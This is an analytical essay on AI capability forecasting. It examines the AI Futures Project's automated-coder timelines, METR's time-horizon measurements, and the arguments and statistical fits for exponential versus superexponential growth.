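The AI Futures Project first revised its model's inputs in April, in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo cut his median for the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

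Neither forecaster listed a change to *d* as a reason for the revision. Faster progress than expected could mean that the current pace is quicker, that acceleration is stronger, or both, and they attributed it to the current pace. The acceleration already in the model would have accounted for little of the revision, because only three months had passed since the model's release. With *d* at 0.92, one doubling shortens the next only from 5.5 months to about 5.1. Much of the change came from new measurements and from reassessing old ones.

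In its August update, the AI Futures Project reduced the model's dependence on *d* by adding two more ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires, one based on coding uplift and the other on the leading AI company's revenue. The forecasters prefer the uplift method, which in its simplest form assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. With these inputs, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

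The shape of growth matters less here because the milestone is only a few doublings away. The table uses Kokotajlo's doubling time and threshold, but varies the starting uplift and applies a doubling factor to uplift minus 1. The lowest starting value, 1.04, is the bottom of the range from a METR study and roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound. The highest is the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff.

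| Coding uplift today | Doublings to an uplift of 20 | Wait if *d* = 0.9 | Wait if *d* = 1 | Wait if *d* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | 30 months | 44 months | 67 months |
| 2 | 4.2 | 18 months | 21 months | 25 months |
| 4 | 2.7 | 12 months | 13 months | 14 months |

With a starting uplift of 2, raising *d* from 0.9 to 1.1 delays the milestone by 7 months. On the exponential curve, changing the starting uplift can move the date by two and a half years. Uncertainty about the equation is now smaller, and much of the remaining uncertainty is about a number that researchers could, in principle, measure.

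Forecasters do not yet have a good measurement of how fast uplift grows. The Anthropic surveys put uplift at 1.25 with one model and 4 with another about seven months later, which would make the doubling time roughly 2 months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was above the company's usual trend. The 1.25 is also a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean, so they are not directly comparable. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly out of deference to other researchers.

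The full model still assumes a shape for uplift. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve with a ceiling above 100%, so AI eventually does all of them. Kwa had called the default ceiling of 105% somewhat arbitrary. Uplift accelerates as AI gets close to doing every task, but far from the milestone, uplift minus 1 grows almost exponentially.

The revenue method assumes that revenue grows exponentially with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI abilities. Revenue had so far risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters also have to guess what level of revenue would correspond to an automated coder and whether the relationship will hold.

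Each forecaster combines the three methods by weighting them, with uplift getting the most weight. The group had earlier replaced a choice of growth curves with a distribution for *d*, so it has returned to a mixture, though the weights now apply to different measures of progress. Within each method, the forecasters still draw inputs from distributions, and *d* still affects the part of the forecast based on time horizons.

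All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, since he chose the inputs without calculating the dates they implied. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the methods share the model's projections of computing power and its account of how AI speeds up research, so an error in either would affect every date. The AI Futures Project also acknowledged that its forecasters might have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs.

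Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the combined model was overconfident. It gave him a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. His complaint resembles the one about Kwa's model, although the combined model has several times as many parameters and three ways of anchoring the date.

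## What justifies giving faster-than-exponential growth substantial weight?

In their April 2025 forecast, Lifland gave superexponential growth 45% of the weight and Jurkovic gave it 40%. To justify those weights, they need a reason to expect each doubling of the time horizon to take less effective compute than the last, even if AI did nothing to speed up research. AI's help with research cannot be that reason, because the model adds that help to every curve separately.

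Forecasters who give faster-than-exponential growth substantial weight have offered two conceptual arguments for doing so. One is about what it would mean for an AI to outdo humans at every task length, and the other is about the skills that long tasks require. They have also cited the faster trend since 2024.

The forecast originally included a fourth argument, which Lifland agreed to remove after titotal showed that it counted against acceleration. The argument was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them (reportedly about seven months for GPT-4 and one month for xAI's Grok 3), which was taken as a further sign of acceleration. But if two models come out 24 months apart, and the first waited seven months for release while the second waited one, their training finished 30 months apart. A graph of release dates therefore makes progress look a quarter faster than it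 was.

### The infinite-horizon argument

Kwa and colleagues set out the first conceptual argument in an appendix to their paper on time horizons. Restated for the 80% horizon and effective compute, it has four premises:

1. An AI's 80% time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%.
2. An AI that can do every task expert humans can do, at least 80% of the time, has no such length, so its horizon is infinite.
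3. Such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute.
4. Exponential growth gives a finite horizon at every finite level of effective compute.

The horizon must therefore grow faster than exponentially at some point. An infinite horizon in this sense means only that an AI can do tasks that take people arbitrarily long, not that it is all-powerful.

titotal found the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable. Taken literally, he wrote, it would be a task that a human could finish only with infinite time. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, who is a physicist, made a similar objection in the discussion of the December 2025 model. If the task is to move a number of one-kilogram blocks by one metre, an infinite horizon would seem to require infinite energy. But the argument needs no infinitely long task. A machine that moves blocks as fast as a person does uses a finite amount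 of energy for any particular number of blocks, and its horizon is infinite if there is no number at which it falls behind.

The April 2025 forecast itself contains a more serious objection, which is to the second premise. METR scores an AI on whether it completes a task, not on whether it does better than a human. Human success rates fall as tasks get longer. If an AI's success rate keeps falling too, it will eventually drop below 80%, however capable the AI is, so the horizon will be finite. titotal pointed out that the argument relying on this premise was the only one for a curve that reaches infinity, and that the forecasters had not been willing to endorse it.

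METR's formula can't settle the matter, because its S-shaped curve falls towards zero for any finite horizon and so assumes that success rates keep falling at task lengths nobody has tested. In December 2025, Lifland distinguished three possibilities for an AI with better planning skills than humans. Its success rate might rise with task length, fall but level off above 80%, or fall below 80%. Only the last gives a finite horizon. He thought it substantially less likely than the other two, but not negligible.

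### Human time and intrinsic difficulty

Lifland traced much of the disagreement to two meanings of task length. Human-relative length is the time a task takes people who succeed at it. Intrinsic length stands for some objective difficulty, such as the number of steps. An infinite horizon makes little sense for intrinsic length, because there is always a task with more steps. With human-relative length, an AI has an infinite horizon if it can do every task that humans can.

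The physicist's comparison with chess shows how much the two meanings can differ. Chess programs have kept improving long after overtaking every human, and their ratings are still finite. But if a researcher measured chess puzzles by how long grandmasters need to solve them, a program that solved every puzzle a grandmaster could solve would have an infinite horizon, whatever its rating. Lifland expects something similar for AI in general. He thinks the Epoch Capabilities Index, which doesn't measure tasks in human time, will probably rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute and eventually level off.

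Lifland uses the human-relative meaning because he hasn't seen a precise version of the other meaning, and because it is closer to METR's method. METR (2026) describes the time horizon in human terms, as an amount of serial human labour. Lifland adds two conditions that are not in METR's paper. The AI must work as fast as the median programmer who does similar tasks at the company, and it may use only its share of computing power. If 1% of the company's programmers would work on a task, the AI gets 1% of the computing power available for automation.

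He then tested the second premise with a thought experiment in which the AI is simply the company's own programmers, sped up 100 times. If their performance never varied, they would finish every task within the time allowed, and their horizon would be infinite. In reality, a programmer sometimes follows an unlucky path and runs out of time. But the sped-up programmers have time for 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, each has a probability *p* of success, and the programmers can tell when they have succeeded, their overall chance is

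1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

This is above 80% whenever *p* is above about 1.6%. With a millionfold speed-up, which Lifland considers a better comparison for a superintelligent AI, the threshold for *p* falls to 1.6 in a million.

The result depends on how *p* changes as tasks get longer. The professionals METR timed succeeded in about half of their attempts at its longer tasks. If *p* starts at one half and halves with each doubling of task length, it drops below 1.6% after five doublings and below 1.6 in a million after about 18. The horizon is then very long but finite. Repeated attempts also help only if failures come from bad luck rather than lack of skill. Lifland's best guess was that sped-up programmers would do better on longer tasks, where luck averages out, but he wasn't confident. The experiment moved him towards expecting infinite horizons.

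### A toy model with two straight lines

One of the AI Futures Model's developers answered the physicist with a toy model of why the horizon might run off to infinity. Both a human and an AI achieve more the longer they work. After a time *t*, the human has achieved *H* + *ht* and the AI *A* + *at*. Today's AI starts ahead because it knows so much (*A* is larger than *H*), but the human makes faster progress afterwards (*h* is larger than *a*). The human catches up at

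*t* = (*A* − *H*) ÷ (*h* − *a*)

This crossing point is the AI's time horizon. As *a* approaches *h*, the horizon goes to infinity, even though the AI has improved only slightly. The horizon can therefore reach infinity without an infinite improvement in ability.

Suppose the AI's head start stays the same. The horizon then doubles whenever the gap between *h* and *a* halves. If *a* rises by the same amount every year and the first halving takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The horizon becomes infinite after four years, and the doubling factor *d* is 0.5. If the gap instead shrinks by the same percentage every year, the horizon doubles at a constant pace and never becomes infinite. The toy model can therefore produce exponential or faster-than-exponential growth, depending on how the AI improves. The horizon becomes infinite only if *a* eventually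 overtakes *h*, which is close to what the infinite-horizon argument assumes.

The physicist doubted that straight lines were realistic, because giving an AI more computing power on a problem tends to bring smaller and smaller gains, and eventually none. But he expected human performance to level off too. If the AI's ceiling is higher than the human's, the AI will still be ahead on every sufficiently long task, so ceilings alone don't make the horizon finite. The model compares the AI with a human, which METR's scoring does not do, so the objection about absolute scoring remains unanswered.

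### When would the acceleration begin?

*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, challenges the third premise. Even if superintelligence requires superexponential growth, it doesn't follow that such growth will happen. The current path may simply not lead to superintelligence. The essay considers this the more natural conclusion, but allows that AI development could soon switch to another path.

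The essay also suggests that a superintelligent AI might have a horizon of thousands, millions or billions of years instead of an infinite one. Lifland thinks that even a very long finite horizon might imply superexponential growth. A forecaster could estimate the arrival date of superintelligence by other means, guess what horizon it would have, and find that no exponential trend reaches that horizon by that date.

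This fallback argument favours superexponential growth only for someone who already expects superintelligence before exponential growth would reach time horizons of a million to a billion working years. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 26 minutes in August 2025, so a million working years is about 32 doublings away and a billion is about 42. With a doubling time of 4 months, exponential growth reaches those horizons in 2036 and 2039. With 7 months, it reaches them in 2044 and 2050.

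Even if all four premises are true, they don't determine when growth stops being exponential. For example, the horizon could double at a constant pace until it reaches 125 years, Lifland's median requirement for an automated coder, and then jump to infinity. This would satisfy every premise, yet the automated coder would arrive no earlier than with exponential growth. Lifland accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until just before the singularity, but his best guess is that the change will be less abrupt and the acceleration will show up earlier. Kwa, in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, accepts that there is a good argument for eventual superexponential growth, but says there is little data on how strong it will be.

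The physicist questioned whether forecasters need the part of the curve where the time horizon becomes infinite. A programmer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software does ten years of it, so an AI that could reliably complete ten-year tasks would already be superhuman. He suspected that a horizon of one month at 80% reliability might be enough. Exponential growth could take AI past both horizons and on to thousands of years. If he is right about the threshold, the infinite-horizon argument could be correct and still have little effect on the forecast date.

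### Skills that carry over to longer tasks

Lifland's other argument is less precise, but it bears more directly on when acceleration begins. Its premises are:

1. Short tasks depend mainly on specialised knowledge, while long ones depend mainly on general skills such as planning, dividing up the work, and noticing and correcting mistakes.
2. These general skills are much the same from one long task to another, while specialised knowledge differs from task to task.
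3. When an AI improves at a widely shared skill, it gets better at many tasks at once.

Progress on long tasks should therefore be more sudden, and doublings at long horizons should take a smaller amount of effective compute. Lifland compares doubling the horizon from one minute to two with doubling it from 1,000 years to 2,000. The first mostly requires more knowledge. The second requires the AI to repeat a cycle it has already gone through countless times, in which it divides the project into parts, attempts one, and then moves on, tries again or revises the plan.

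titotal's objection to the first premise is that long projects require knowledge too. An amateur who follows tutorials and copies code might manage a week-long job, but a year-long job takes someone with years of experience. Kwa adds that all of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most tasks that take people months involve working with others. METR's results therefore can't show what an AI with a three-year horizon could do on a three-year project with a manager and colleagues.

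The second premise is easier to defend for humans than for AIs. As the LessWrong essay points out, companies use week-long work trials to choose people for jobs that last years, which makes sense only if success in the trial predicts success in the job. AIs can already pass many such trials but can do far fewer of the jobs. The April forecast raised a similar doubt, because AIs had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

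The difficulty with the third premise is training data. titotal notes that current AI learns from vast numbers of examples, and that there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. One possible answer is that an AI could learn to plan and correct its mistakes on day-long tasks, then apply those skills to year-long ones. But titotal doubts that the skills would transfer.

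METR's records give a little evidence that AIs do acquire general skills of this kind. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. GPT-4 failed 12 times because it kept repeating an action that didn't work, and o1 only twice. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4, and planned badly or chose the wrong tools in 6, compared with 4. Because o1's failures came from harder tasks, the counts aren't directly comparable. They are consistent with AIs having become better at correcting their mistakes, but they don't show that the next doubling will be easier.

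AI time horizons could grow faster than exponentially if AIs get steadily better at catching their own mistakes. *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* describes an idea from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which a long task is a chain of short subtasks and the AI must complete every one. If the AI has a 1% chance of ruining the project in each hour of work, its 80% horizon is about 22 hours, and halving the risk doubles the horizon. Suppose the AI makes many more mistakes but catches 90% of them. Catching 95% would double its horizon, and catching 97.5% would double it again. The second improvement is half the size of the first, so with steady gains in error-correction, each doubling would take less time than the last. If the last few mistakes are much harder to catch than the others, the doublings might not speed up at all.

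Hilton did not accept that general skills let humans do projects of any length, but the LessWrong essay is more sympathetic to the idea. If an AI could do a week of real work, a company could plausibly chain such weeks into a year-long project. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work, so by the time AIs can do a real week, their measured horizon may already be several months. Acceleration would then start later on METR's graph than the argument suggests. The essay still finds inherent superexponential growth plausible, especially for work inside AI companies, where projects are probably short and easy to divide.

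### The faster trend since 2024

The April forecast also cited METR's shorter doubling time for 2024 and 2025. Kwa and colleagues, like Kokotajlo, thought reinforcement learning might have caused the speed-up. It might keep progress faster than the old trend, or it might have provided a one-time gain that would fade once companies had made the easy improvements. Kwa and colleagues thought it would probably raise the growth rate, but they had little confidence in the recent trend, which rested on seven models.

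Neither reading implies that doublings will keep getting shorter. A lasting improvement could move the horizon from one exponential trend to a steeper one, as titotal pointed out. In December 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the speed-up was not strong evidence and said they relied more on the conceptual arguments. Hilton thought it unreasonable to give more than about 5% to a superexponential fit to METR's measurements. Lifland mostly agreed with him about the data, but said much of his own confidence came from the argument from general skills. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* also reports that curves with very different forecasts fit the past data about equally well.

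Peter Johnson accused the forecasters of counting this evidence twice. Their model already assumed that AI was speeding up research, and he thought this speedup alone could explain METR's faster trend. If so, the same trend could not also justify a superexponential curve. He added that, according to Epoch AI's figures, research progress had not accelerated.

Lifland's defence that the two processes are distinct doesn't answer this complaint, because if one process fully explains an observation, that observation provides no further support for the other.

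The forecasters' own numbers suggest that the research speed-up explains very little of the trend. The overall pace would have to double to cut the doubling time from 7 months to 3.5, and the model assumed that AI had raised that pace by only about 5% by early 2025. Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of research only once horizons reached tens of hours. On these estimates, something else caused most of the trend's acceleration and Johnson's explanation fails, though this doesn't show that a superexponential curve is correct.

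Lifland and Jurkovic used the recent trend in two places in the April forecast. It was part of why they chose a first doubling time of 4.5 months instead of 7, and one of their reasons for expecting later doublings to be shorter still. Both uses are appropriate if growth is superexponential, but they make the forecast too early if the speed-up was a one-time gain. Justifying the weight on superexponential growth by the conceptual arguments alone avoids this problem but leaves the weight without support from the data.

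### Is exponential growth the natural default?

The physicist called superexponential curves "unphysical" and thought forecasters should start from exponential growth, both because exponential trends are much more common and because an exponential trend has maximum entropy, meaning it assumes the least. The developer who replied agreed that exponentials are generally more common, but thought METR's trend was a special case because of how METR defines the horizon.

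The appeal to entropy is weak. Maximum entropy is a rule for choosing a probability distribution when the forecaster knows only a few facts, such as the average. It doesn't select a growth curve unless the forecaster first decides what is uncertain and how to measure it. Another reader offered the collapse of a massive star's core into a black hole as a counterexample. The physicist agreed it was a good example, but added that the runaway growth in an exploding nuclear bomb lasts only a moment and releases a finite amount of energy.

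The argument from experience is stronger. A constant growth rate is the simplest description of METR's data, and forecasters need a reason to depart from it. But a model by Hilton shows that what counts as constant depends on which quantity improves steadily.

In that model, a task is as hard as its hardest subtask, and longer tasks have more subtasks. Treat a task as *n* random draws of difficulty and an AI's ability as the highest of *m* draws from the same distribution. Each of the *m* + *n* draws is equally likely to be the highest, so the AI succeeds with probability

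*m* ÷ (*m* + *n*) = σ(log *m* − log *n*)

This is METR's S-shaped curve with a slope β of 1. The logarithm of *m* behaves like a chess rating, and if it rises steadily, the time horizon grows exponentially. In the toy model with two straight lines, steady improvement in *a* makes the horizon grow faster than exponentially. The AI improves at a constant rate in both models. Anyone who calls exponential growth the default is therefore assuming that AI ability behaves more like a chess rating than like the slope *a*, and we can't yet tell from METR's data which comparison is better.

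### From the arguments to a weight and a curve

In December 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo said that their thinking on this point had been underdeveloped in April and that they should have given superexponential growth more than 45%. They said this even though their new model predicted later dates overall.

Whether the arguments justify such a weight depends on how far away the milestone is. To reach 45%, a forecaster who is 80% sure that the horizon will eventually become infinite also needs a 56% chance that acceleration starts early enough to matter. If acceleration starts at a horizon of one month, in line with Lifland's guess, the first doubling from there might take 4.5 months and each later one 10% less time than the last. Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half is so close to that starting point that the acceleration hardly changes his date. Lifland's ten-year threshold is seven doublings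 beyond it, so his wait falls from 73 months to about 65. Acceleration from the start would cut his wait to 37 months.

The arguments therefore support a larger weight for Lifland than for Jurkovic, but the two forecasters chose almost the same one.

The arguments provide very little basis for the figure of 10%. The infinite-horizon argument works equally well with any *d* below 1. The toy model gives 0.5 if *a* rises steadily, far below the April model's 0.9. The closest thing to a derivation was a remark on the AI 2027 website that going from one week to one year might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each of these steps is roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, so the remark is consistent with the 10% figure. titotal accepted the arithmetic but doubted that the remark was true even of humans, and wanted a measurement to support it.

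The table shows how much the wait for Lifland's ten-year threshold depends on the word "twice". It converts different versions of the remark into values of *d* and gives the wait for each, assuming that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and that there is no research speed-up.

| Week to year, compared with hour to week | *d* | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Equally hard | 1 | 73 months |
| 1.2 times easier | 0.97 | 59 months |
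| 1.5 times easier | 0.93 | 46 months |
| Twice as easy | 0.89 | 35 months |
| Three times easier | 0.83 | 26 months |

Someone who finds Lifland's account of planning skills convincing could reasonably choose any of the last four rows. Changing the assumption from 1.5 times easier to three times easier brings the date forward by 20 months. Nobody has measured how difficult week-long and year-long tasks are for AI well enough to say which figure is closer to the truth.

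## Can the evidence so far decide between the curves?

The two accelerating curves that titotal fitted to METR's data matched the past about equally well but diverged sharply by 2030. He also drew six curves that someone could defend using the same data. The table shows when each curve reaches the 80% horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland required for a superhuman coder.

| Curve | What it assumes | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
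|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential | Jurkovic's central inputs, with the research speed-up | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| New normal | The pace of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | The gradual acceleration since 2019 continues | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's trend | The average pace since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
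| Last gasp | Growth levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of them. Most require a reason for trusting some points more than others. Anyone who prefers the first curve has to dismiss the earliest AIs' horizons as too short to mean anything, and anyone who prefers the third has to treat the years before 2024 as a slower era that is over.

The mid-2026 dates have passed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal research from August to October 2026 and found that it advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous work. That is hard to reconcile with the company having a superhuman coder. But a forecaster could keep the curve and question the threshold instead, since a long time horizon might not be enough to make an AI a superhuman coder. Testing the curves themselves requires measured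 horizons.

### Fitting more than a straight line

Kwa and colleagues kept to an exponential in 2025. They found that it fitted much better than linear or hyperbolic growth, and that a logistic (S-shaped) curve would not begin to level off until far in the future. The exponential already accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, so a more complicated curve could improve the fit only slightly. titotal agreed with this choice because there were so few data points.

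The simplest hyperbolic curve, on which each doubling takes half as long as the last (*d* = 0.5), fits the data poorly. This is evidence against superexponential growth this strong over the whole period since 2019, but the AI 2027 model used a *d* of 0.9, which is much closer to exponential.

Jonas Moss made a fuller comparison in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026). He treated METR's tasks like exam questions, giving each task a difficulty and each AI an ability. Tasks that take people longer are harder on average, but two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. He tried four paths for ability over time. The table gives his average dates for reaching two 50% horizons.

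| Path of ability | One month | 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never | none |

All four curves scored about equally well at predicting results left out of the fit. The power law can show either accelerating or slowing growth, and the fitted version accelerated. That alone would count against slowing growth, but the curve that levels off fitted about as well.

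Kwa replied that METR had data back to 2019 and expected the longer record to favour the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law. Moss refitted the curves to every AI and found that the curves' scores were even closer together. The older AIs also put a kink in the trend that is hard to fit with a single smooth curve. He thought a line with a break around the release of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 looked like a better fit to METR's original graphs than a plain line, but he did not test this.

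### A forecast that progress would level off

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that a plateau was as plausible as continued exponential growth. They used METR's 50% horizons for 15 leading AIs, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025, and fitted an S-curve:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set the timing and steepness of the rise. The fit puts the curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at that point, and the best AIs then had horizons of about two hours, which implies a ceiling of roughly four hours.

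Their second model multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI's basic abilities and one for its trained ability to reason step by step. If one technology starts improving quickly as another levels off, the product can keep growing rapidly until the last one slows. The researchers put the first inflection point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. If this model is right, sustaining exponential growth would require another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

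They compared the models by mean squared error, the average squared gap between fitted and measured horizons.

| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Basic ability and reasoning, both S-shaped | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Basic ability and reasoning, both flexible curves | 512 |
| Basic ability and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

Ge and colleagues warned against treating this as a fair comparison. They measured the errors on the same data they had used for fitting, and their two-part models had more parameters than METR's line. The fitting methods also differed. METR's line was fitted by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon, the single S-curve by minimising errors in the horizon itself, and the two-part models were fitted to AIs' successes and failures on individual tasks.

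The last row shows how much the results depend on the method. With the reasoning term close to zero, the two-part exponential model becomes METR's exponential, so it could have fitted the horizons at least as well. Its error was eight times larger because the researchers had fitted it to something else. Using squared errors in the horizon itself also gives most of the influence to the newest AIs, because a 10% error on a two-hour horizon counts nine times as much as a 100% error on a four-minute one.

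Later AIs soon passed the implied ceiling. According to METR's data, as copied in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours, GPT-5.2 had 5.9 and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had 12. These figures come from METR's newer task suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, so the equivalent ceiling is about six hours. The Opus 4.6 estimate alone does not quite rule out that ceiling, because its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. But in May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

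The two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, so earlier measurements are a weaker test of it. But its growth forecasts were already too low. METR's original line was at a little over 4 hours in mid-2026, or between 6 and 7 hours after the same adjustment. The researchers could refit their S-curves with a higher ceiling, and they had presented the plateau as a possibility rather than a firm forecast. The 2026 measurements rule out a plateau at about six hours on METR's tasks, but not a higher one.

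### A changing doubling time

METR's estimates of the doubling time fall from 196 days for the whole series since 2019 to 89 days for AIs since 2024. Steady acceleration would give shorter doubling times for later starting years, but so would a single change in 2024 from a slower exponential trend to a faster one, because estimates that start later include less of the slow period.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. Since 2023, it was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one. METR attributed the difference to lower estimates for older AIs and higher ones for newer AIs. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The AIs themselves had not changed, but over ten doublings this 34-day difference adds up to about 11 months.

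In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting program. The program had penalised steep success curves, which made every curve a little too shallow, according to a METR research note by Alexander Barry. This had raised the 50% horizon for the strongest AIs, and the correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, a 20% cut equals about a month of progress.

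A forward test shows that one year of data can do little to distinguish the curves. The AI 2027 model started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025. Opus 4.6 came out just over 11 months later. The table shows the 80% horizon each of several curves would have predicted for that date, calculated from Lifland's central inputs in every row except the first.

| Curve | 80% horizon after 11.4 months |
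|---|---|
| Exponential, 7-month doubling time | 46 minutes |
| Exponential, 4.5-month doubling time | 87 minutes |
| Superexponential, no research speed-up | 102 minutes |
| Superexponential, corrected research speed-up | 2.2 hours |
| Superexponential, research speed-up as first published | 3.7 hours |

Opus 4.6's measured 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, with a 95% interval of 27 to 170 minutes. Only the last row falls outside that interval. The comparison is rough because the 15-minute figure came from the old suite. It counts against the fastest of these curves but doesn't settle whether growth is exponential or superexponential.

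The AI 2027 forecasters faced the same problem in 2025. Kokotajlo described new METR results as consistent with their superexponential prediction but said it was much too early to call. The forecasters later described the results as minor evidence, mostly about how fast the doublings were happening rather than whether they were getting shorter.

### When the tasks run out

If an AI still succeeds at more than half of METR's longest tasks, its success curve has not crossed 50%. METR then has to extend the curve beyond its tasks to estimate where it will cross, and that estimate depends heavily on the curve's slope.

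Suppose a suite has ten tasks that each take people 16 hours, and an AI has a success curve as steep as Opus 4.6's. A fitted curve that matches the AI's success rate on those tasks implies the following horizons.

| Tasks solved, out of ten | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16 hours |
| 6 | 32 hours |
| 7 | 66 hours |
| 8 | 165 hours |

One more success at least doubles the horizon, so with a doubling time of four months, it would look like four months of progress or more. A real fit also uses the shorter tasks, which reduces the effect, but METR's suite has the same weakness. It contains about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) counts only 14 in the range most relevant to the leading AIs of the time, so one or two more successes could noticeably lengthen a horizon.

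Barry tested how much Opus 4.6's result depended on such details. In one test, he changed the data so that the AI succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved its performance but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because without failures on easy tasks the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to just over 7 hours, and using other reasonable success curves changed it by a factor of up to about 1.5.

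The human times are uncertain too. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. Commenting on Moss's analysis, he said only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them.

These errors are larger than the early difference between the curves. Suppose an AI has a horizon of 12 hours and the next doubling takes four months. After a year, exponential growth gives a horizon of 96 hours and superexponential growth with *d* at 0.9 gives 125. METR's error bars have been about a factor of two in each direction, so one measurement could not distinguish the curves. Comparisons between AIs tested on the same tasks are somewhat more precise. After two years, the horizons would be about 770 and 5,000 hours. That difference would be large enough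 to detect, but only with tasks many times longer than any now in the suite.

A result of "at least 16 hours" can therefore rule out a plateau below 16 hours, but the true horizon could still be 20 hours or 200.

### How task length relates to difficulty

METR's method assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They used a flexible curve to convert the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. By all 12 of their measures, their models predicted success on groups of tasks left out of the fit better than METR's approach did.

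The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks in the flat region were about equally hard for AI on average, however long they took people. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This changes the estimates most for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. Some of their new horizons lie outside METR's 95% intervals. These AIs came shortly before the apparent speed-up of 2024, so the sharpness of any bend there depends partly on the statistical model, though the general rise does not. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential trend, and when they plotted each AI's estimated ability instead of its horizon, the rescaled values almost exactly matched METR's original graph.

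Outside the flat region of their curve, each doubling of task length added roughly the same difficulty, up to the longest tasks in the suite. This doesn't support the original AI 2027 curve's assumption that doublings get easier from the start. It provides little evidence about Lifland's later guess that this effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, because METR had no tasks that long.

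The nearly straight part of the curve may not continue. If tasks that take between a week and a month are about equally hard for AI, a small gain in ability would raise the horizon from a week to a month, and growth would look superexponential. If difficulty rises steeply over that range, the horizon would appear to plateau even if ability kept improving steadily.

### Signs of faster progress in late 2026

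METR updated its graph in November 2026, adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but that AIs were weaker at work requiring judgement. AIs designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. Longer tasks raise the suite's ceiling, but METR had to estimate how long people would need for the added tasks, which brings back the problem of noisy task lengths.

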